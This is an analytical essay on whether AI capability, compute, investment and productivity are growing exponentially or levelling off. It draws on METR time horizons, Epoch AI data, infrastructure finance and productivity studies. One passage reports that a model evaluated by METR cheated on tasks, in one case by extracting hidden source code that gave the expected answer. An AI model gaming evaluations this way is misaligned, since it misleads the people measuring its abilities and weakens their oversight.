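Task length in minutes is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. They found that difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. When they plotted ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the result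 almost matched METR's line, and they don't dispute the exponential trend.

### The ceiling of METR's tasks

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its method had penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. METR also tested how other reasonable choices would change its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Leaving out tasks that were already public lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Giving the model a perfect record on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered it to 9 hours, because failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and for a strong model a shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

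The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. By January, people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the rest are estimates, and METR's analysis implies that about a fifth of its estimates are off by more than a factor of four. No task took longer than 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which in practice made the time horizon another test with a maximum score.

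Cheating has also made AI capability harder to measure. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had not detected a higher rate of cheating in any public model.

In November, METR published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that the horizon is still doubling, about every 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly tenfold a year. That is slower than the 89 days METR found in January, but the difference is no larger than the one the January change of tasks produced, so it isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

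### Fitting an S-curve to the data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed case for an S-curve. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models by release date, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow in absolute terms, far in the future. The paper's fit puts it in the past, on June 6, 2025.

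Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. On the raw scale, missing GPT-5's horizon by a fifth adds far more to the error than missing GPT-2's entirely, so the newest few models determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they judged the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

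Later models allow a better test. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 before the preprint came out in February 2026, although the estimate's uncertainty interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes 200. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6. Even the lowest of the estimates for that model, 7 hours 11 minutes, is about twice the implied ceiling, so the simple S-curve was wrong.

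Ge and colleagues also offered a model with two S-curves, one for a model's base ability and one for reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. They multiplied the two together:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

When quantities are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates add up. A new component can therefore keep total growth high while an old one flattens, and total growth stops only when every component has stopped growing. The fit put the inflection points at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

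The forecast of a slowdown has done poorly so far. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it would have reached about five and a half hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 reached twice that in February, so even the exponential forecast was too low. METR's November update still found no flattening. Base ability doesn't seem to have levelled off either. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without letting them write out any reasoning, which measures something close to base ability in the two-part model. It found that their horizon had doubled about every year since 2019, to about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

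Ge and colleagues can reply that they forecast a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough, and that AI developers may have found one. That condition makes the two-part model hard to refute, because any continued growth could be the start of another S-curve. In the preprint, they called the plateau a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal of METR. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

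METR generally responds to logistic fits by saying that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings. The worked example above supports this second point, but the same sensitivity means the data can't rule out a ceiling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends an exponential fitted to ten of OpenAI's models to the end of 2030, five years beyond its last data point, which assumes that growth won't approach a ceiling before then.

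### Is growth faster than exponential?

The doubling times counted from 2019, 2023 and 2024 get steadily shorter, which could mean either that growth is faster than exponential or that it sped up once. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* says that a line with one break around the release of o1 looks like a better fit to METR's original graphs than a single straight line.

That analysis also fitted four shapes to METR's January data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The horizon was forecast to reach one month in September 2028 under steady growth and in November 2027 under the faster kind of acceleration. Under the S-curve, it almost never reached one month. A commenter who works on METR's estimates objected that the shapes other than steady growth would fit AI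 models from 2019 onwards badly. A refit that included the older models still didn't distinguish between the four.

Progress on METR's measure has fallen well short of the acceleration in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August.

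*METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast pace since 2024 to developers starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from tasks that a program can grade. This spending could grow very fast only while it was a small part of the total. The post therefore predicted that capability growth would fall back in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. METR's November figure is still about tenfold.

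A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale, so harder tests can take over as models reach top scores on easier ones. The points have no natural meaning, but a steady yearly gain in points corresponds roughly to a steady doubling time for the horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than it did before.

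AI capability growth may have accelerated again since October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that scores on the company's version of the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before that month (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, was not the cause. METR attributes most of the change to AI's help with the research.

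The finding rests partly on three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, on public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and has otherwise kept its old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

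OpenAI's own reading of the index shows much less change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI put progress at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, its scores could have sped up more than the industry's best. Even a real doubling of pace would be a single change of rate, and growth faster than exponential would need more than one.

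### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

In the same announcement, OpenAI also reported results from its own researchers' work. Its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting METR's curve to each date's pair of figures gives a 50 percent horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, which is a doubling about every five months. But two data points are too few to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

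The level is far below the working-week horizon that Astra reached on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is also widening, since OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had already criticised the tasks as unrealistic and METR's sample of human testers as small and biased.

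METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One possible reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. AI could therefore keep improving exponentially on checkable tasks but much more slowly on work that needs judgement.

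METR (2026) cautions that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double the degree of automation, even on the same work. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

### Computing power, and runs that ended

Training compute has also grown exponentially, but its limit is easier to see. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), training compute doubled about every six months in the decade to 2024, while the efficiency of microprocessors doubled about every two years. Compute therefore grew about fourfold a year and efficiency about 1.4-fold, so the remaining growth of about 2.8-fold a year had to come mostly from using more chips for longer. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $17 billion in five years and about $3 trillion in ten. Spending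 can't outgrow the economy for long, so even with ample power and chips, compute growth must slow unless computing becomes cheaper much faster.

Nobody has identified a comparable limit for ability itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

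Aircraft speed shows how a series of S-curves can end. Each type of engine, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets, improved until it reached its limits, and a better type took over. The speed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. It would have been wrong to predict that aircraft would never fly faster than propeller planes, or that speeds would keep rising as they did in the jet age.

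The clock speed of processors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose for decades, then levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and the cost of computing kept falling. METR's time horizon could likewise level off while AI kept improving in ways that METR's tasks don't measure.

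## Do power, chips and capital limit AI as they limited past technologies?

Hybrid corn stopped spreading when seed producers ran out of suitable land. AI developers could run short of chips, electricity or money, because they train each generation of models with far more computing power than the last. So far, shortages have raised prices and left some customers waiting, but total supply is still growing fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is slower than in 2023.

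### Why spending has to slow

Computing power grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more of it. The two rates multiply:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity roughly tripled each year, so each dollar bought about 25% more capacity than the year before. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the growth in capacity came from higher spending.

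Growth in total spending on AI computing, like growth in the cost of a single training run, must eventually slow to the economy's pace. If spending grew only as fast as US output, at about 5 percent a year including inflation, and computing power per dollar rose 25 percent a year, total computing power would grow about 1.3-fold a year (1.05 × 1.25). It would double every two and a half years, compared with every seven or eight months when it was tripling annually. Growth would slow sharply but continue, as it did for many technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data that rose steeply and then settled into steady growth.

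The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. Their October plans still totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates $1 trillion with about 3 percent of US GDP, which makes $725 billion about 2.2 percent. This share is only a rough guide to scale, because some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI. The table shows how the share would grow if US output rose 5 percent a year.

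| Yearly growth in the four companies' spending | Share of US GDP in 2028 | First year above 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 6.2% | 2029 |
| 45% | 4.2% | 2031 |
| 25% | 3.1% | 2035 |

If the four companies' spending kept growing at 77 percent a year, it would exceed total US output by 2034. The lower rates are close to what forecasters expect for 2027. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports that Capital Economics, a research firm, expects the largest data-centre companies' spending to rise 25 percent, from around $800 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives Bank of America's 2027 estimate as $1,163 billion, a rise of about 45 percent if it covers the same companies.

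### How earlier investment booms ended

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that AI will absorb a larger share of American output than any earlier infrastructure boom. The historical averages below come from the March and September drafts of his paper.

| Boom | Period | Average share of US GDP | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% | Financial panics, first in 1873 |
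| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Investment collapsed in the 1930s Depression |
| Telecoms | 1996–2003 | about 1% | Crash of the early 2000s |
| AI, measured | early 2026 | 1.4% | Continuing |
| AI, projected | 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Continuing |

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* measured AI investment at 1.4 percent of GDP, already above the averages for electrification and telecoms but below the average for railways. AI therefore holds the record only if Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion in spending over eight years comes true. He estimates that data-centre capacity costs $41 billion per gigawatt, which implies about $7.5 trillion for the 183 gigawatts he expects by 2032. The rest is for projects that will finish later. In March he had projected spending of 2.8 percent of GDP. He also lowered his figure for highway construction between 1956 and 1973 from 1.6 to 1.1 percent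 of GDP.

The measured share is uncertain too. Epoch AI attributes to AI all investment in computers above the 2015–2022 trend, so a rise in spending on ordinary office computers would also count. Furman (2026) points out in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that most of the equipment is imported, so the spending adds much less to American output than its size suggests.

The earlier booms in railways, electricity and telecoms all ended when the money ran out. Overinvestment in railways contributed to the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1896, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. Electric utilities kept building through the 1920s, then cut investment in the Depression, when holding companies that had borrowed heavily to buy local utilities failed. Telecom companies nearly tripled their capital spending between 1995 and 2000, and when the sector crashed, only a small fraction of their fibre-optic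 lines was in use.

The technologies kept spreading after the crashes. Railway building resumed after 1873, and the idle fibre later carried internet traffic. An AI crash would leave less behind, because about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which goes out of date far sooner than track or fibre. The historian Ahamed (2026), who has written a book on the 1870s railway boom, says the comparison with AI leaves him "genuinely frightened".

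### Electricity and grid connections

A shortage can raise an input's price, slow the growth in its quantity, or do both, but it slows AI's growth only if the quantity grows more slowly. The physical demands are easiest to see for electricity. An ordinary server rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of current AI chips can draw well over 100. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 American households. At that rate, the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032 would use as much as 155 million households, more than the country has. About 57 gigawatts are installed now, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

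Getting a grid connection, transmission capacity and permits can take several years. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft calls electricity the binding constraint in many places. Developers have partly got around this by building where power is available, since the computers that train a model don't have to be near its users. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic will rent 1.43 gigawatts spread over five sites, each with its own developer, instead of waiting for a single large connection.

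The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI reported in June. It should be rising more slowly if electricity were holding back the largest projects. Microsoft did cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports, but a lack of power may not have caused the delay. The cut is 3 percent of Microsoft's plan and less than 1 percent of the four companies' total.

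Political opposition could become a stronger limit than engineering. CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, because some politicians want a moratorium on construction. Projects that already have permits will probably go ahead, so any effect on capacity would take time to appear. In September, Nevada's governor ordered the state to trim its tax breaks and ask data centres to pay for the energy and water they need, according to IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026).

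### Memory and advanced chips

Memory is the input in shortest supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes it as becoming a binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and also dominate high-bandwidth memory. The paper therefore suggests using Korean export prices to track the cost of data-centre inputs.

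In a preliminary Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of memory chips, other direct inputs to data centres, and software had together risen enough to lift headline inflation. The software increases may partly reflect new AI features. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and expected prices might rise further for a time because demand exceeded production capacity. At the end of that month, Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reported forecasts that memory prices would rise another 40 to 50 percent in the next quarter.

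Consumers are paying part of the cost of the shortage. Apple raised the prices of some of its most popular products by about 20 percent, and Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by about 25 percent, Madison365 reports. Apple blamed data centres' demand for memory and storage. In November, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said demand for logic chips, which do the calculating, had also outstripped supply. He expects price pressure to ease as manufacturers add capacity, according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*.

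Chip production has kept growing through the shortage. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and Epoch AI attributes the rest of the increase to more powerful designs. These figures cover one supplier in one quarter, but they fit the industry's longer trend.

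The shortage has affected users more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more by May 2026 than at the start of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in April because the company didn't have enough servers. These shortages show that use would have grown faster with more chips, but they don't show that the supply of chips has stopped growing exponentially.

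Higher memory prices could still slow growth indirectly. If they make each AI system more expensive, developers have to increase spending even faster to keep computing power growing at the same pace. Software can make up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Construction and lead times

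Epoch AI has argued that the growth of computing power will soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can start with a modest data centre, sell what it produces and then decide whether to invest more. When the next step costs hundreds of billions of dollars and takes longer to finish, investors have to commit before they know whether the previous step was profitable. Epoch expects them to take smaller steps, which would slow growth even if chips and electricity were plentiful.

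Measurable delays don't yet show this. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, took about three months to install new equipment in spring 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. However, installation is only the last stage of a project and the easiest to shorten.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for rising capital spending alongside flat construction starts, which might be an early sign of supply constraints. According to IPM, the value of data-centre construction more than doubled in the two years to August 2026, to about $85 billion a year, while all other construction fell 8 percent. The annual value of new house and apartment construction fell by $29 billion as that of data-centre construction rose by $48 billion.

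The economist Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that AI spending causes much of the decline in other investment by pushing up interest rates. High rates discourage house building more than chip purchases, because a house takes decades to pay for itself and a chip becomes obsolete within years. House building may also have fallen for other reasons. If Krugman is right, AI is avoiding the limit partly by taking money and materials from the rest of the economy, which can continue only while other industries have investment left to lose.

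### Finance and revenue

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle equalled 38 percent of the cash from their operations in 2020 and 69 percent in 2025. Their forecasts imply 113 percent in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). They can no longer pay for the build-out from their own cash flow. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

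In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described a shift from cash to debt, and borrowing has continued since. LaC News24 reports that the five companies issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Lenders have so far financed AI computing, even for companies with short records. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The largest deal provides $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the sale, agreed to cover most of the lenders' possible losses on $30 billion of it. Most of that guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has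 no guarantee, will be repaid last and pays 8.5 percent.

These guarantees make loans cheaper but do less to reduce the overall risk, because a fall in AI demand would hurt Anthropic and Broadcom at the same time. Equipment makers also financed their customers during the telecom boom, and some of those customers went bankrupt. Finance.ua reports that Meta now plans to raise $95 billion with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

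Signs of financial strain are appearing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in a day after third-quarter results, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Over the summer, prices for insurance against default implied about a 50 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. Yet higher financing costs have not visibly slowed capital spending by the four largest companies, which reached a record of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

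Repaying the money depends on revenue that doesn't exist yet. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry needs about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return, compared with around $100 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, CNA reports. Revenue would have to grow about 80 percent a year. If US output grows 5 percent a year, $3.7 trillion would equal about 8 percent of it in 2032, though some of the revenue would come from customers abroad. Capital Economics has a lower estimate of the revenue needed, $2 trillion by the early 2030s, and considers even that very unlikely.

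Recent growth has been much faster than 80 percent a year, though from a small base. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The comparison with $100 billion is also too pessimistic because Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn AI revenue through their cloud businesses. But part of that revenue is money that OpenAI and Anthropic pay them for computing, so it can't all be added to the total.

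### How long growth can continue

These shortages could show AI running into the same physical limits as earlier technologies, since such limits first appear as expensive memory, late deliveries and rationing. Or they could be a normal result of very fast growth, since supply has continued to expand and high prices encourage chip makers to build more factories. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that trends in computing power, investment and energy use could all continue until 2030. It listed changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

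Sales of AI chips should soon help to settle the matter. If spending rises 25 percent in 2027, as Capital Economics expects, and each dollar again buys 1.25 times as much computing power as the year before, new computing capacity will grow about 1.6-fold that year. With Bank of America's forecast, it would grow about 1.8-fold. The same calculation gives 2.2-fold for 2026, close to the 2.5-fold trend that Epoch measured. Either forecast therefore implies a clear slowdown, caused by slower growth in spending rather than a lack of power or chips.

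The leading developers could keep increasing their computing power at the current pace for longer than the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would use about 80 percent of the total within five years.

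After that, they could grow only as fast as total computing power. To keep quadrupling that total, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch doesn't predict that progress would stop in 2029 if the growth of computing power slowed, because even constant spending would add chips for years and researchers would continue to improve the models. But it thinks fourfold growth could last only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

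## Has AI raised productivity sooner than steam, electricity or computers did?

Investors in data centres will get their money back only if AI helps its customers produce more. Controlled studies of single tasks often find that it does. But output per hour in the United States grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, about the same as its average since 2019. Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has had no clear effect on national productivity, and neither had steam, electricity or computers at the same age.

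### How long earlier technologies took

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated that steam added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water power was cheap in many places. Steam's contribution rose to about 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850 and nearly 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, as engines became more efficient and railways spread.

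| Technology | Start of the count | Clear rise in productivity growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity, US | Niagara Falls plant, 1894 | After 1915 | About 20 years |
| Computers, US | Microprocessor, 1971 | About 1995 | About 24 years |
| Generative AI, US | ChatGPT, 2022 | Not yet clear | 4 years so far |

As with adoption, the start dates are debatable. Counting from the early 1950s, when businesses bought their first computers, would make the delay more than 40 years.

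In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. The paradox ended in the mid-1990s, when growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent a year, its average since 1973, to nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates that information technology added 0.77 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 1974 to 1995, 1.5 points from 1995 to 2004 and 0.64 points from 2004 to 2012. Even before 1995, then, computers contributed more than steam did at its peak, and Crafts concluded in 2002 that the real puzzle was why anyone had expected more.

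Part of the delay comes from the slow replacement of equipment. Drawing on Crafts's work, Slater, an economist at Oxford Economics, warned that a general-purpose technology can have small or even negative effects on growth at first, because each year's investment is a small fraction of the capital in use, Investor Daily reports. Slow replacement of equipment matters less for AI, which runs on devices people already own. The other cause of delay, the need to reorganise work, applies just as much to AI.

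### Why early figures can mislead

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how reorganising distorts the statistics. A firm that adopts a new technology also has to train staff, design new procedures and clean up its records. This is an investment, since it pays off for years, but accountants usually treat it as a running cost. The firm's workers therefore spend time making something that never appears in measured output. Years later the new procedures raise output, and because no one recorded them as capital, the gain looks like pure productivity growth. In simplified form:

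measured growth − true growth = s_K · g_K − s_I · g_I

Both growth rates are for total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. s_I is hidden investment as a share of output, and g_I is the growth rate of that investment. s_K is the share of income that the accumulated hidden capital earns, and g_K is that capital's growth rate.

Suppose hidden investment is 2 percent of output and growing 40 percent a year, while hidden capital earns 1 percent of income and is growing 30 percent a year. Omitting the investment lowers measured productivity growth by 0.8 points and omitting the capital raises it by 0.3 points, so measured growth is 0.5 points too low. This is the dip of the J. Ten years later, the investment might be 3 percent of output and growing 5 percent a year, while the capital earns 4 percent of income and is growing 10 percent a year.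 The two effects are then 0.15 and 0.4 points, so measured growth is 0.25 points too high, which is the climb of the J.

For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that the level of TFP was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. They inferred the size of the hidden investment from how highly investors valued companies that owned computers and software, so an overvalued stock market would inflate the estimate.

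Measuring the hidden investment would help to distinguish a technology in the dip of the J-curve from one with a negligible effect. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2026) notes that AI companies often record the costs of training models, refining data and building applications as expenses. It therefore argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution, by counting huge capital outlays, and understates its wider effect. But few firms that use AI have begun the reorganising that produced the J-curve in earlier eras, so there may not be much hidden investment outside the AI industry.

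### Single tasks

The best evidence for an effect comes from experiments on narrow tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments and randomly let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work higher. *Generative AI at Work*, a workplace study of about 5,000 customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by about 15 percent. Novices gained about twice as much, and the most experienced agents gained little.

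METR's trial of experienced programmers in early 2025 found the opposite. Sixteen developers listed real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them about a fifth.

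A larger follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers returning from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers its new figures unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them unaided. One finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by refusing. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true time saved is likely larger. But the figures could also overstate the benefit, since some developers chose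 different kinds of work when they had AI, and finishing that work faster isn't necessarily worth more.

### From code to software people use

Programmers who write code faster don't necessarily produce more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studied a company that had set its developers a target of doubling output with AI. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues check before the code becomes part of the product. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month.

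The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of its pull requests. That share fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. AI-written pull requests took about 22 percent longer from start to finish than others by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. They may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, since pull requests that undo earlier changes grew more slowly than pull requests overall, but some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted.

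Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the same loss across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't. Each generation of tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) further, but the gains shrank at each later stage of development.

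| Stage | Effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits, with tools that complete lines of code | +40% |
| Commits, adding agents that work interactively | +140% |
| Commits, adding agents that work on their own | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces also rose moderately, but total usage did not, so even the 30 percent figure may overstate what users gained.

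Their explanation is that people remain the weak link in the chain. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. At 1 or above, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input holds output back. If coding (A) and human work such as planning, reviewing and releasing (H) matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

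output = (½ · A^−3 + ½ · H^−3)^(−1/3)

Increasing A by 180 percent while H stays the same raises output by only 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26 percent. On this reasoning, better coding tools would add little more output until AI can also do much of the human part or people change how they do it.

Estimates for programmers in general are lower still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code output by 3.6 percent.

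### From tasks to the whole economy

Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for small changes, an industry's productivity gain raises the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) by that gain multiplied by the industry's weight in GDP. If software made up 3 percent of GDP, a 30 percent gain in software would add only 0.9 percent to national productivity.

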